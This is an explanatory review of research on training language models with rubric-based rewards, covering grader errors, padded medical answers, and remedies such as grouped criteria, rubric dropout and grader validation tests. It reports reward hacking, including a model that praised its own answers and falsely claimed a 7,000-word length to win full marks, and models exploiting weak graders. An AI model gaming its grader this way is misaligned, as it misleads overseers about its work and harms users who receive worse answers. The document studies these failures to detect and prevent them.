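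In the medical run graded by GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, but the panel's score peaked at .379 after 250 steps and had fallen to .360 by step 450. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the same model peaked at .293 and then fell to .277, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached .316. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in wrongly accepted criteria when GPT-4o-mini graded them.

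Mahmoud and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in 53,447 of these cases. In 36.0%, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as two symptoms when the rubric asked for three. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29.4% it accepted a related point instead of the one required. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many errors as GPT-4o-mini, but its errors were split among the three types in nearly the same proportions.

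In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model that learned the cruder trick of praising its own answers. They first trained it to imitate science answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view, then used rubric-based reinforcement learning. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for remarks about the rubric or their own correctness, structure or length. The grader gave full marks to one physics answer in which the model wrote that its response was at least 7,000 words long and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria."

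When Wang and colleagues told the same grader to ignore such claims and regrade the flagged answers, the model's average score fell from .830 to .404, so a high training score can mean little if nobody reads the answers. The behaviour isn't inevitable, since only 1.7% of answers were flagged when the model was prepared differently before reinforcement learning.

### When the rubric leaves things out

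Training with a better grader did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader and had the three panel models compare its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The same panel judged both times, so a difference between weak and strong graders can't explain the reversal.

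The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The largest loss was in conciseness, as the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

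Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were weighted heavily toward what an answer includes. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on things an answer must contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was on being correct or leaving something out. A rubric's author can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way it might be misleading or bloated.

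After training, the model met 42.5% of the criteria for things to include, up from 27.6%, while its score on the other kind of criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers such as "consult a healthcare provider", which a model can add to almost any answer without knowing any more medicine.

The judges without a rubric were still given some instructions about what mattered, though. They had to rate completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety before giving an overall score, and to place a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The mark for factual correctness depended on the number of false claims, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. An answer three times as long would therefore get a lower mark even if the same proportion of its claims were false.

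That may be roughly what happened. As answers met more criteria during training, the number of incorrect claims tended to rise, but the proportion of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to the rubric score. A patient who reads three false statements instead of one may still be worse off. But the 78.4% partly reflects instructions that favoured short, accurate answers. Judges who cared more about completeness might have preferred the trained model more often.

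The reversal was also weaker with HealthBench's human-written rubrics. On the 718 prompts where both kinds of comparison had a clear winner, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% when it used the rubric and the untrained model on 57% when it didn't. Correctness and things to avoid make up 22.5% of HealthBench's weight, so the smaller reversal fits the researchers' explanation.

In science, the model trained with rewards from GPT-OSS-120B won 37.6% of comparisons judged without a rubric, although its overall rating fell by just 0.31. The declines were much larger with rewards from GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of grader and field, so they can't say how much these results would vary between runs.

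### Equal points for unequal work

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar collapse but attributes more of it to the weighted sum. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. "Coverage" is the score on the criteria for individual conversations, and "appropriateness" the score on the more general consensus criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both.

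| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 26.6 | 32.1 |
| Appropriateness | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| Average length (characters) | 3,000 | 11,700 |

The figures for the trained model are averages of three training runs, and appropriateness fell sharply in all three. It also fell from 62.5 to 29.5 in a model twice the size. When the researchers repeated the training and checked the model every 50 steps, most of the decline came in the first 50 of 300 steps, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9.

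One test prompt reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that the emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

To see why training might produce such answers, suppose that the model meets criterion i with probability p(i). If all the weights are positive, its expected reward is:

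expected reward = (sum of w(i) × p(i)) ÷ (sum of w(i))

Each criterion adds to the score in proportion to its weight, however hard it is to meet. For example, a rubric might have 30 equally weighted criteria, including one for correctly deciding whether the patient needs emergency care and one for a reminder to drink fluids. If the model makes the right decision 40% of the time and mentions fluids 20% of the time, training it to always mention fluids raises the expected reward by 0.8 ÷ 30, or about 0.027. Improving its decisions from 40% to 50% is probably much harder, but raises the expected reward by only about 0.003.

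The easy gain is also easier to find. If two of eight sampled answers happen to mention fluids, they get a slightly higher reward, and the next update makes mentioning fluids more common. Better decisions require medical reasoning that the model may rarely produce. The researchers are arguing about what the reward encourages and don't claim to prove what training will do.

They also tested the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to imitate those of trained models, then measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

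| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Add a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

Paraphrasing shouldn't affect the quality of an answer, so score changes of about one point are probably noise. By that standard, neither deleting the key advice nor recommending a needless test detectably lowered the score. If the effects add up, an answer that dropped its key advice and named one more item would gain about 6 points. Any developer could run this check on a rubric before paying for a training run.

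Length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness. When the researchers halved the maximum answer length, appropriateness was still only 27.1, although the answers remained more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Combining the same criteria differently, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the loss, so compensation seems to have been part of the problem, alongside the missing penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues describe.

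The measured drop in appropriateness depends heavily on the grader. It was only 8.2 points when the grader was a model from the same family as the training grader, but 28.1 points when the grader was DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Appropriateness is itself a rubric score, so the drop shows that training the model to meet one set of criteria made it worse at meeting another. A separate comparison of whole answers was needed to find out which model was better overall.

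### Losses hidden by a rising total

The total score can also rise while one of its components falls. If conciseness has 5% of the weight, a model that loses 40 points on conciseness and gains 10 on every other component raises its total by 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5 points. Someone who watches only the total will see the improvement and miss the drop in conciseness.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained Qwen3-4B on general chat prompts and sorted the rubric criteria into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. As the total score rose, communication style stagnated. Within that dimension, the score for conciseness fell steadily because the model was adding redundant or irrelevant material to meet more of the other criteria.

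Since the dimensions overlap, Xia and colleagues also removed the part of each score that they could predict from the other dimensions. The remaining part of the factual reliability score fell during training. This means that factual reliability did worse than the other scores would predict, though the answers may not have become less factual. The fall in conciseness is more direct evidence, and it matches the growth in answer length from 3,744 to 5,180 characters between steps 400 and 600.

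But the trained model still scored higher than the untrained one on a separate chat benchmark, where a model judge compares whole answers. Its score rose from 61.75 to a peak of 70.79, then fell to an average of 67.41 over the last third of training, so by this measure training went on too long.

### Better writing, disputed science

The evidence against rubric rewards is strongest in medicine, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also covers models trained on science, dialogue and writing. For each field, two model judges compared pairs of answers without a rubric. They judged answers on usefulness, relevance and fit to the user, and counted unnecessary length against them. The paper excludes ties and cases where a judge's choice changed when the order of the answers was reversed.

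The table also gives the change in a broader measure of appropriateness. For this measure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked whether an answer addressed the main request first, suited the user, avoided padding and separated supported claims from uncertain ones.

| Field | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
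| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In writing, both judges preferred the trained model almost every time, and its appropriateness improved. Both also favoured the trained model in dialogue, though GPT-5.6-luna only slightly. Medicine was the only field where both preferred the untrained model.

The judges reached opposite conclusions in science. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the trained model in 15 and the untrained model in 151, with no clear preference in the rest. The researchers explain that the trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges disagreed about whether the extra material was worth the length.

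DeepSeek-V4-Pro's own verdicts in science also conflict. In the pairs where it preferred the trained model, at most 1% of that model's answers passed its check for padding, compared with 35–42% of the untrained model's. It preferred the longer answers despite marking nearly all of them as padded. The appropriateness results alone suggest that training harmed dialogue and, on this judge's evidence, science too, but the overall verdicts suggest that it helped.

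The editing test explains only some of the differences between fields. Naming an item raised the reward most in medicine, where the collapse was worst, and did not raise it in science. The researchers attribute the loss of appropriateness in science to the addition of relevant material that no criterion covered, which raised the reward by 10.8 points. But the same kind of addition raised it by 18.9 points in writing, where the answers improved. The researchers do not explain that result, though they suggest that the writing model may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

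Multiple-choice tests, which involve no rubric, gave mixed results. After training in science, the small model's average on GPQA-Diamond rose from 41.1 to 44.7, but individual runs ranged from 39.4 to 48.0. After training in medicine, its score on a set of medical exam questions fell from 65.2 to 62.6. Both changes are small compared with the collapse in medical appropriateness, so training seems to have changed how the models answer more than their knowledge of the subject.

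### What human experts preferred

The main weakness of this evidence is that language models gave nearly all the overall verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts, but only on single criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro likewise agreed with physicians on HealthBench's consensus criteria almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (.62 compared with .65), though it did worse on complex responses. No doctor compared the trained and untrained models' answers as wholes. The split verdict in science shows how much the result can depend on the choice of judge. In JudgmentBench, a model's rankings of legal answers agreed only weakly with lawyers' rankings.

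Doctors could have done this, since physicians in *ClinAlign* compared whole answers to about 14 times as many queries as the panel judged for Mahmoud and colleagues. Until doctors do the same for these models, it remains possible that they would forgive the extra length, or object to the missing advice even more strongly than the judges did.

The best evidence from human judgement comes from research planning, and it is favourable. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had a language model extract research goals and rubrics from published papers. One goal was to design a system that improves the documentation of software tools for use by language models. Each final rubric had ten criteria, covering both requirements stated in the goal and unstated features a good plan would need.

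The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write the plans. The grader was a copy of the same model from before training, and it stayed fixed throughout. Only the grader saw the rubric, which came from a paper that had already tackled the problem. This should make checking a plan easier than writing one.

Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans from the trained and untrained models. They preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the research goals (p < 0.01). They considered these plans sounder, more likely to lead to good outcomes and more useful to graduate students. They also approved 84% of the automatically extracted grading rubrics.

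Several features of the training may have helped. Plans grew much longer in early experiments, so Goel and colleagues penalised final plans that exceeded a strict length limit, while letting the model reason at any length beforehand. The grader also counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan followed seven general guidelines. These ruled out vague proposals, overlooked flaws and inconsistency with the rest of the plan, among other things, so just mentioning the right item shouldn't have been enough to meet a criterion.

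The task may also matter, since completeness is probably more valuable in a research plan that an expert will study than in advice to a worried parent. The experts didn't compare plans from models trained with and without the length limit or the guidelines, so we can't tell from their preferences which of these made the difference.

No one carried out the plans, so the experts were judging how promising they looked. They also judged only machine learning plans. Goel and colleagues report relative improvements of 12–22% on goals from medical papers and recent preprints in other fields, but these are again improvements in rubric scores from a panel of models.

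## Can a training reward protect overall quality?

If adding up criteria can reward worse answers, the obvious remedy is to base the reward on one score for the whole answer. Developers were doing this before they tried rubrics. In the usual method, people pick the answer they prefer from each pair, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Its score for each new answer then serves as the reward. Because people judged the answers as wholes, the score can reflect qualities that nobody thought to list. But the score only predicts what people would prefer, and the model being trained can learn to exploit its errors.

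Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with one fixed reward model, the "gold" model, standing in for people. They trained language models to raise the scores of other, imperfect reward models and tracked what the gold model thought of the answers. The gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed this curve:

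gain in gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the trained model's answers differ from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the size of the imperfect reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. With α = 2 and β = 1, for example, it peaks when d is about 2.7 and is back to zero when d is about 7.4.

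A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward as the model being trained moves away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty raised the score from the imperfect reward model at a given distance, but it didn't measurably raise the gold score.

The same curve fits methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024). Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so length can't be the only thing these methods exploit. Collecting more human choices might help, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit rule for how the number of choices affects the curve. A developer can't use their results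 to work out how many to collect.

A reward model can learn to reward anything that sways the people whose choices it predicts, including length, a confident style or flattery. Language models that judge whole answers respond to length too. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run in which a small model's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, rose from 27.7% to 40.0%. The length-adjusted rate rose only from 28.9% to 31.9%. If GPT-4.1's overall verdicts had been the reward, writing longer answers might have been the easiest way to increase it.

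### Grouping the criteria

Most of the other remedies keep the rubric but change how it produces a reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which reported the collapse in medical answers, proposes a method called ProRubric. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, each covering one phase of the task, such as ruling out an emergency. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

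S(k) = product of q(i) over the criteria in group k

reward = (sum of W(k) × S(k) over all groups) ÷ (sum of W(k))

Here q(i) is 1 if the answer meets a desirable criterion or avoids a fault, and 0 otherwise. W(k) is the sum of the weights in the group, ignoring minus signs. Here is one way to group the paracetamol rubric from the first section. Answer A has everything except a correct dose, and answer B has only the dose and the warning signs.

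| Group | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe treatment (correct dose, no aspirin) | 17 | no | yes |
| When to get help (warning signs) | 6 | yes | yes |
| Care at home (time between doses, fluids, plain language) | 10 | yes | no |
| Reward | | 16 ÷ 33 = 0.48 | 23 ÷ 33 = 0.70 |

The weighted sum put A ahead by 0.64 to 0.60, and grouping reverses the order. But the result depends on how the groups are drawn. The time between doses could just as well go under safe treatment. B would then fail that group and score 6 ÷ 33, or 0.18, while A would score 0.33.

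Grouping also changes which improvements are worth making, because learning to meet an easy criterion adds little reward until the model reliably meets the others in its group. Suppose a model learns to state the time between doses in every answer instead of one in five, but meets the other two criteria for care at home only half the time each, independently. Its expected reward rises by 0.06, compared with 0.12 if the points were added up separately. If it already met the other two criteria every time, the gain would be 0.24.

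ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause. The clause names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the answer fail the group whatever else it contains. This covers faults missing from the original criteria, such as a needless, high-risk test.

The researchers compared ProRubric with two simpler changes. One grouped the criteria without rewriting them, and the other had the grader read the whole list and give one score from 1 to 10, as in the best version of Gunjal and colleagues' method. These are the results for the smaller medical model, averaged over three training runs.

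| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Groups with original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

ProRubric and the whole-list score each recovered nearly 40% of the appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost, and both increased coverage. The whole-list score is much simpler, but ProRubric did better in science, where it recovered 7.5 of the 11.2 points lost, while the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

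Most of the gain in medicine seems to come from no longer scoring each criterion separately and adding up the points, rather than from strictness. When the researchers gave partial credit within ProRubric's groups, appropriateness was 36.3, about the same as with all-or-nothing scoring. Removing the failure clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points.

All these models remained far below the untrained one on appropriateness. ProRubric still adds its groups' scores together, so a model can earn points by adding material, and the ProRubric model's answers were more than three times as long as before training. Two model judges disagreed when they compared whole medical answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric model in about two thirds of the pairs with a clear winner, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

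A penalty for moving away from the original model worked better with ProRubric than Gao and colleagues' results suggest. With a moderate penalty, appropriateness was 48.0, coverage was 30.5 and the average answer was 4,900 characters long. The same penalty helped the weighted sum only a little, which scored 27.9 for appropriateness and 27.7 for coverage. The researchers tried several penalty strengths, so the best one may look a little better than it would in a new experiment.

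The model with the highest appropriateness score was trained without the rubric as a reward. It learned to imitate a published set of answers, each the best of six by rubric score, and reached 66.3, well above the untrained model. Picking the best of six answers probably gives less opportunity to exploit a rubric than hundreds of training steps do, although the result also depends on the quality of the published answers. But imitation lowered the small model's score on medical exam questions by 5.7 points, and a model twice its size lost 12.0 on the science test GPQA-Diamond.

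Appropriateness is a better test than the training rubric because training didn't use the appropriateness criteria, but the scores still come from a language model rather than physicians.

### Hiding criteria at random

A rubric that stays the same throughout training gives the model time to find shortcuts. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore randomly leave out some of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, each time they calculate the reward. They leave out the same criteria for every answer to a prompt, so the scores stay comparable. The grader still checks the full list, so the method adds no grading work.

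Suppose each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out. An answer that leads its group by 5 points because of one criterion keeps the whole lead half the time and loses it the other half. An answer that leads by half a point on each of ten criteria also keeps 2.5 points on average, but with a standard deviation of only 0.8. The model should therefore learn more slowly from a trick that satisfies one criterion than from an answer that is better in many ways. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it is why the method works.

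They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and checked them every 20 steps with a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The checks used rubrics from HealthBench Hard for medicine and from ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, for science. These are the stronger grader's scores for the largest, 8-billion-parameter model.

| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, no dropout | 31.2 | 67.5 |
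| Best score, 50% dropout | 31.5 | 69.8 |
| Average over steps 400–600, no dropout | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| Average over steps 400–600, 50% dropout | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the best score in medicine. It mainly slowed the later decline, and the decline in science was still large. Leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

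Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria require much the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Keeping or dropping them as a group raises this to 50%, and it further improved the stronger grader's scores in both fields and at every model size.

The stronger grader also used rubrics, so these results show that the model exploited GPT-4o-mini's mistakes less, but not that readers would prefer its answers. Xia and colleagues also tested 50% dropout on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark on which a model judge compares whole answers without a rubric. The average score late in training rose from 67.4 to 69.5, so dropout had at least a small benefit there.

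### Repairing the rubric

Before training, RubricArmor, the method in *Rubric Armor*, looks for criteria that the rubric's author forgot, which neither grouping nor dropout supplies. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw, and another confirms that the flaw makes the answer substantially worse. A third then revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the changes. This process repeats for up to seven rounds.

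For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but says it is in Asia would get full marks, so the repair adds a check on the continent.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. The repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The figure was 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing a flawed answer. The rubrics hardly grew during the repairs, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

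The method in *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) was next best, at 74.0%. It builds rubrics from answers that the model in training didn't write. The reasoning is that training pushes a model towards the highest-scoring answers, so scoring mistakes matter most among those answers. A rubric that separates poor answers from decent ones may be useless once every answer is decent.

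Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models on 2,000 chat prompts with each kind of rubric. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those adjusted for length or style. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval, one model scored 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training with rubrics written in one attempt, and 33.6% after training with RubricArmor's.

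These are mostly overall verdicts, which makes them more relevant to holistic quality than another rubric score, but GPT-4.1 gave all of them. The method also depends on a language model to detect flaws. If neither the attacker nor the quality judge detects that an answer would confuse a patient, the rubric won't penalise it. An attacker that tries a few answers before training may also miss a shortcut that the model finds later.

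Rubrics can also change during training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), a language model compares pairs of answers and uses the comparisons to write new criteria. These resemble Sadler's emergent criteria, which markers discover only while reading. For instance, if the model being trained starts to praise its own answers, a comparison could lead to a criterion against self-praise.

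Models trained this way outscored models trained with fixed human-written rubrics and models trained on a single overall score from a judge. The test rubrics contained none of the new criteria, so the higher scores weren't simply credit for meeting criteria the method had added. But the test still used fixed rubrics, so it couldn't show whether readers valued whatever the new criteria contributed.

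### Adding a holistic score

A rubric and a reward model have different weaknesses, so using both might protect against each. Xia and colleagues tried this for general chat, after changing how the rubric produces its reward. To stop the total from rising at the expense of conciseness, they scored each dimension of the rubric separately, converted each score to the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average, and averaged the dimensions with equal weight. Without the standardising step, equal weights gave worse results than the ordinary weighted sum, probably because dimensions with widely spread scores dominated.

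They then added the score from a reward model trained on preferences. A helpful answer does well on both the rubric and the reward model, so simply adding the two scores would count the overlap twice. To avoid this, they used the rubric dimensions to predict the preference score and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. If an answer's preference score is 1.2 standard deviations above average and its rubric scores predict 0.9, only the remaining 0.3 counts, after rescaling. This difference should reflect qualities that the rubric misses.

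| Reward | Arena-Hard score, averaged over the last third of training |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.8 |
| Rubric, weighted sum | 67.4 |
| Rubric, balanced dimensions | 72.5 |
| Preference score | 77.1 |
| Weighted sum plus preference score | 78.1 |
| Balanced dimensions plus what remains of the preference score | 79.6 |

The preference score alone did much better than the rubric alone, and adding the rubric to it gained only 1 to 2.5 points. Gunjal and colleagues had found the opposite, with rubrics beating a single overall score. One reason may be that their overall score came from prompting GPT-4o-mini, which had no special training on preferences. The choice of test may also explain the difference, since the better reward in each case was the one more like the test. Gunjal and colleagues tested mainly on HealthBench, which scores answers with rubrics, while Arena-Hard compares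 whole answers.

The preference model and the Arena-Hard judge may also share biases that human readers don't have, such as favoring polished answers. Xia and colleagues tested the combination only on chat because reward models trained on preferences in medicine and science are not readily available.

A simpler way to add a holistic element is to put one general criterion in every rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, an answer met this criterion if it addressed the question, stayed within its scope and suited the person asking. Adding the criterion raised the medical model's appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric, without reducing coverage.

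This result is less impressive than it looks, because the criterion is nearly the same as the appropriateness test. The training grader also applied it crudely. It rejected 54.0% of the untrained model's unedited answers, 81.7% when the researchers added unnecessary terms from the rubric, but only 57.1% when they deleted the key sentence. The criterion therefore seems to discourage clutter much more than it discourages omitting the most important advice.

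### Knowing when to stop

Developers can also stop training before the answers get worse. The training reward can't show when to stop, because it often keeps rising after quality has started to fall. Developers need a measure that the model isn't being trained to raise, such as a stronger grader's score on separate prompts. Yang, Guo and colleagues used a grader that costs about 20 times as much as the one used in training, so they could afford it only for periodic checks.

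Stopping training early can work as well as dropout, which is more elaborate. In the medical run without dropout, the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2 around step 240, compared with an average of 30.1 late in training with 50% dropout. The comparison is slightly biased towards stopping, because the highest of about 30 checks will be partly luck. Dropout is most useful to someone who doesn't know when to stop.

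Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no outside grader, which they call the self-internalization gap. At each check, the model writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable the model considers those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

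A token is a word or part of a word. If the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3, and a typical token is about 26% less probable without the rubric. As the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them, the gap moves towards zero.

Within each of the four main training runs, the gap correlated at .91 to .97 with the rubric score from the panel of three stronger models. When GPT-4o-mini was the training grader, the gap and the panel's score both stopped improving partway through. In every run, the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A developer can therefore use the gap to watch for the point where a model stops getting better at meeting the rubric and is mainly exploiting its grader's mistakes.

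The gap compares the model with a version of itself that can read the rubric, so it can't reveal a problem with the rubric itself. If following the rubric makes answers long and unfocused, a smaller gap means the model has learned to write that way without seeing the rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the untrained model's medical answers when it judged without a rubric.

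A stronger grader that uses the same rubric has the same limitation. Evaluators have to compare whole answers from different stages of training, without the rubric, to find out when overall quality starts to fall. These checks may need to start very early. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, most of the medical model's decline in appropriateness with a weighted sum came within the first 50 steps. With ProRubric, appropriateness was still 50.3 at step 50 and ended at 35.3, so stopping early would have preserved much more.

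Human experts would be the best judges for such checks, but Goel and colleagues' experts needed 225 hours for one comparison. At that rate, checking five stages of training would take more than 1,100 hours. To save expert time, model judges could compare whole answers at every stage, and experts could check only the version those judges pick. Experts are still needed because the model judges may disagree about which version is better, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna did over ProRubric's medical answers.

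## How should a model grader be tested against holistic judgement?

Before testing a model grader, evaluators should write down how its scores will be used, since evidence that supports one use may not support another. Suppose a health service wants a grader to choose between versions of a chatbot that answers patients' questions. The service might define the construct as how well an answer would serve the patient who asked, considering safety, accuracy, relevance and readability. It should also decide in advance what result would lead it to reject the grader.

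### The work and the judges

Most of the sample should be a random selection of ordinary answers. It should also include weak, excellent, and unusual answers, and answers written specifically to score well. Each kind needs enough examples for a separate result, because a good average can hide failure on a small group.

Task selection can also narrow what a test measures. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks from the Chinese company ByteDance, kept typical tasks with clearly definable success criteria and excluded those that relied on subjective preference. This makes scoring more consistent, but it removes many of the tasks on which experts rely most on overall judgement, so a grader's failures on such tasks would mostly go undetected.

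At least three experts, preferably more, then compare pairs of whole answers. They should work independently, without seeing the rubric, the grader's verdict or the source of either answer. None should have helped write the rubric. If each expert sees some pairs twice, the researchers can separate an expert's inconsistency from stable differences in taste between experts.

The experts' choices also determine the agreement ceiling, the highest average agreement a grader could reach with this panel. It equals the share of experts who chose the majority's answer, averaged over all the pairs. The ceiling for new experts is a little lower, because a small panel's majority depends partly on which experts happened to be on it.

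### Can the grader stand in for an expert?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether a model can replace a human judge. They compare the model with each expert in turn, and measure both against the rest of the panel. For choices between two answers, the test works like this:

1. Leave out one expert. For each pair, calculate the share of the remaining experts who made the same choice as the grader, and the share who made the same choice as the excluded expert.
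2. Let a(G) be the share of pairs on which the grader's figure is at least as high as the expert's, and a(E) the share on which the expert's is at least as high as the grader's. Ties count towards both.
3. Calculate t = (a(E) − a(G) − ε) ÷ (s ÷ √n). Here n is the number of pairs, s is the standard deviation of the difference between expert and grader across pairs, and ε is an allowance for the grader's lower cost. If t is far enough below zero, the expert's lead is reliably smaller than ε, and the grader wins against that expert.
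4. Repeat this for every expert and correct for having run several tests. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and compare the i-th with (i ÷ m) × 0.05 ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m). The grader wins against every expert up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit.
5. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

When experts give marks rather than choices, the test uses distance from the other experts' marks instead of the share of experts who agree. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance (ε) of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for casual online workers. They find that 50 to 100 items are usually enough when ε is 0.2.

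An ε of 0.2 is generous. Suppose the grader disagrees with each of four experts on 45 of 200 pairs. The grader would still pass if the rest of the panel sided with the expert on 36 of those 45. Calderon and colleagues say that the choice of ε can reflect how serious mistakes would be, which is a good reason to use a smaller value for medical advice even though doctors are expensive. Researchers should also report the size of the lead, so that readers can apply their own standard.

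A grader can also pass a test based on marks without being able to tell good work from bad. In one collection of news summaries, the experts' majority mark for consistency was 5 out of 5 in 89% of cases, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that gave every summary a 5 would pass. They propose giving more weight to pieces with rarer marks. A similar problem arises when readers agree little with each other. If three readers' marks follow a bell curve and correlate at .31, as in Diederich's study, then about 58% of the time a program that gives every essay the average mark will be closer to two of the readers than the third reader is. Asking the grader to choose the better of two pieces prevents this, because a grader that can't tell good work from bad can only guess.

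Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten collections of human judgements. On nine of the collections, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. No model passed on the tenth, a set of paired chatbot conversations, where the task was most like choosing between whole answers.

The test needs a good number of judgements from each expert, which is hard to arrange for long documents. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for panels whose members change from item to item. The adapted test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human verdicts on each, replaces one of the three with the model's, and measures agreement before and after. The model passes if agreement falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement in at least 95% of the draws. For example, if human agreement is .60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is .40, so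 the fall must be less than .04.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 collections, and the models passed in 35.3% of the model-collection combinations. The pass rate rose to 47.3% when each model used its best prompt. Some of that rise may be luck, because the study used the same items to choose the prompt and to test it. A developer should choose the prompt on separate items. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below .1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least .2.

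### How much of the panel's view does the grader capture?

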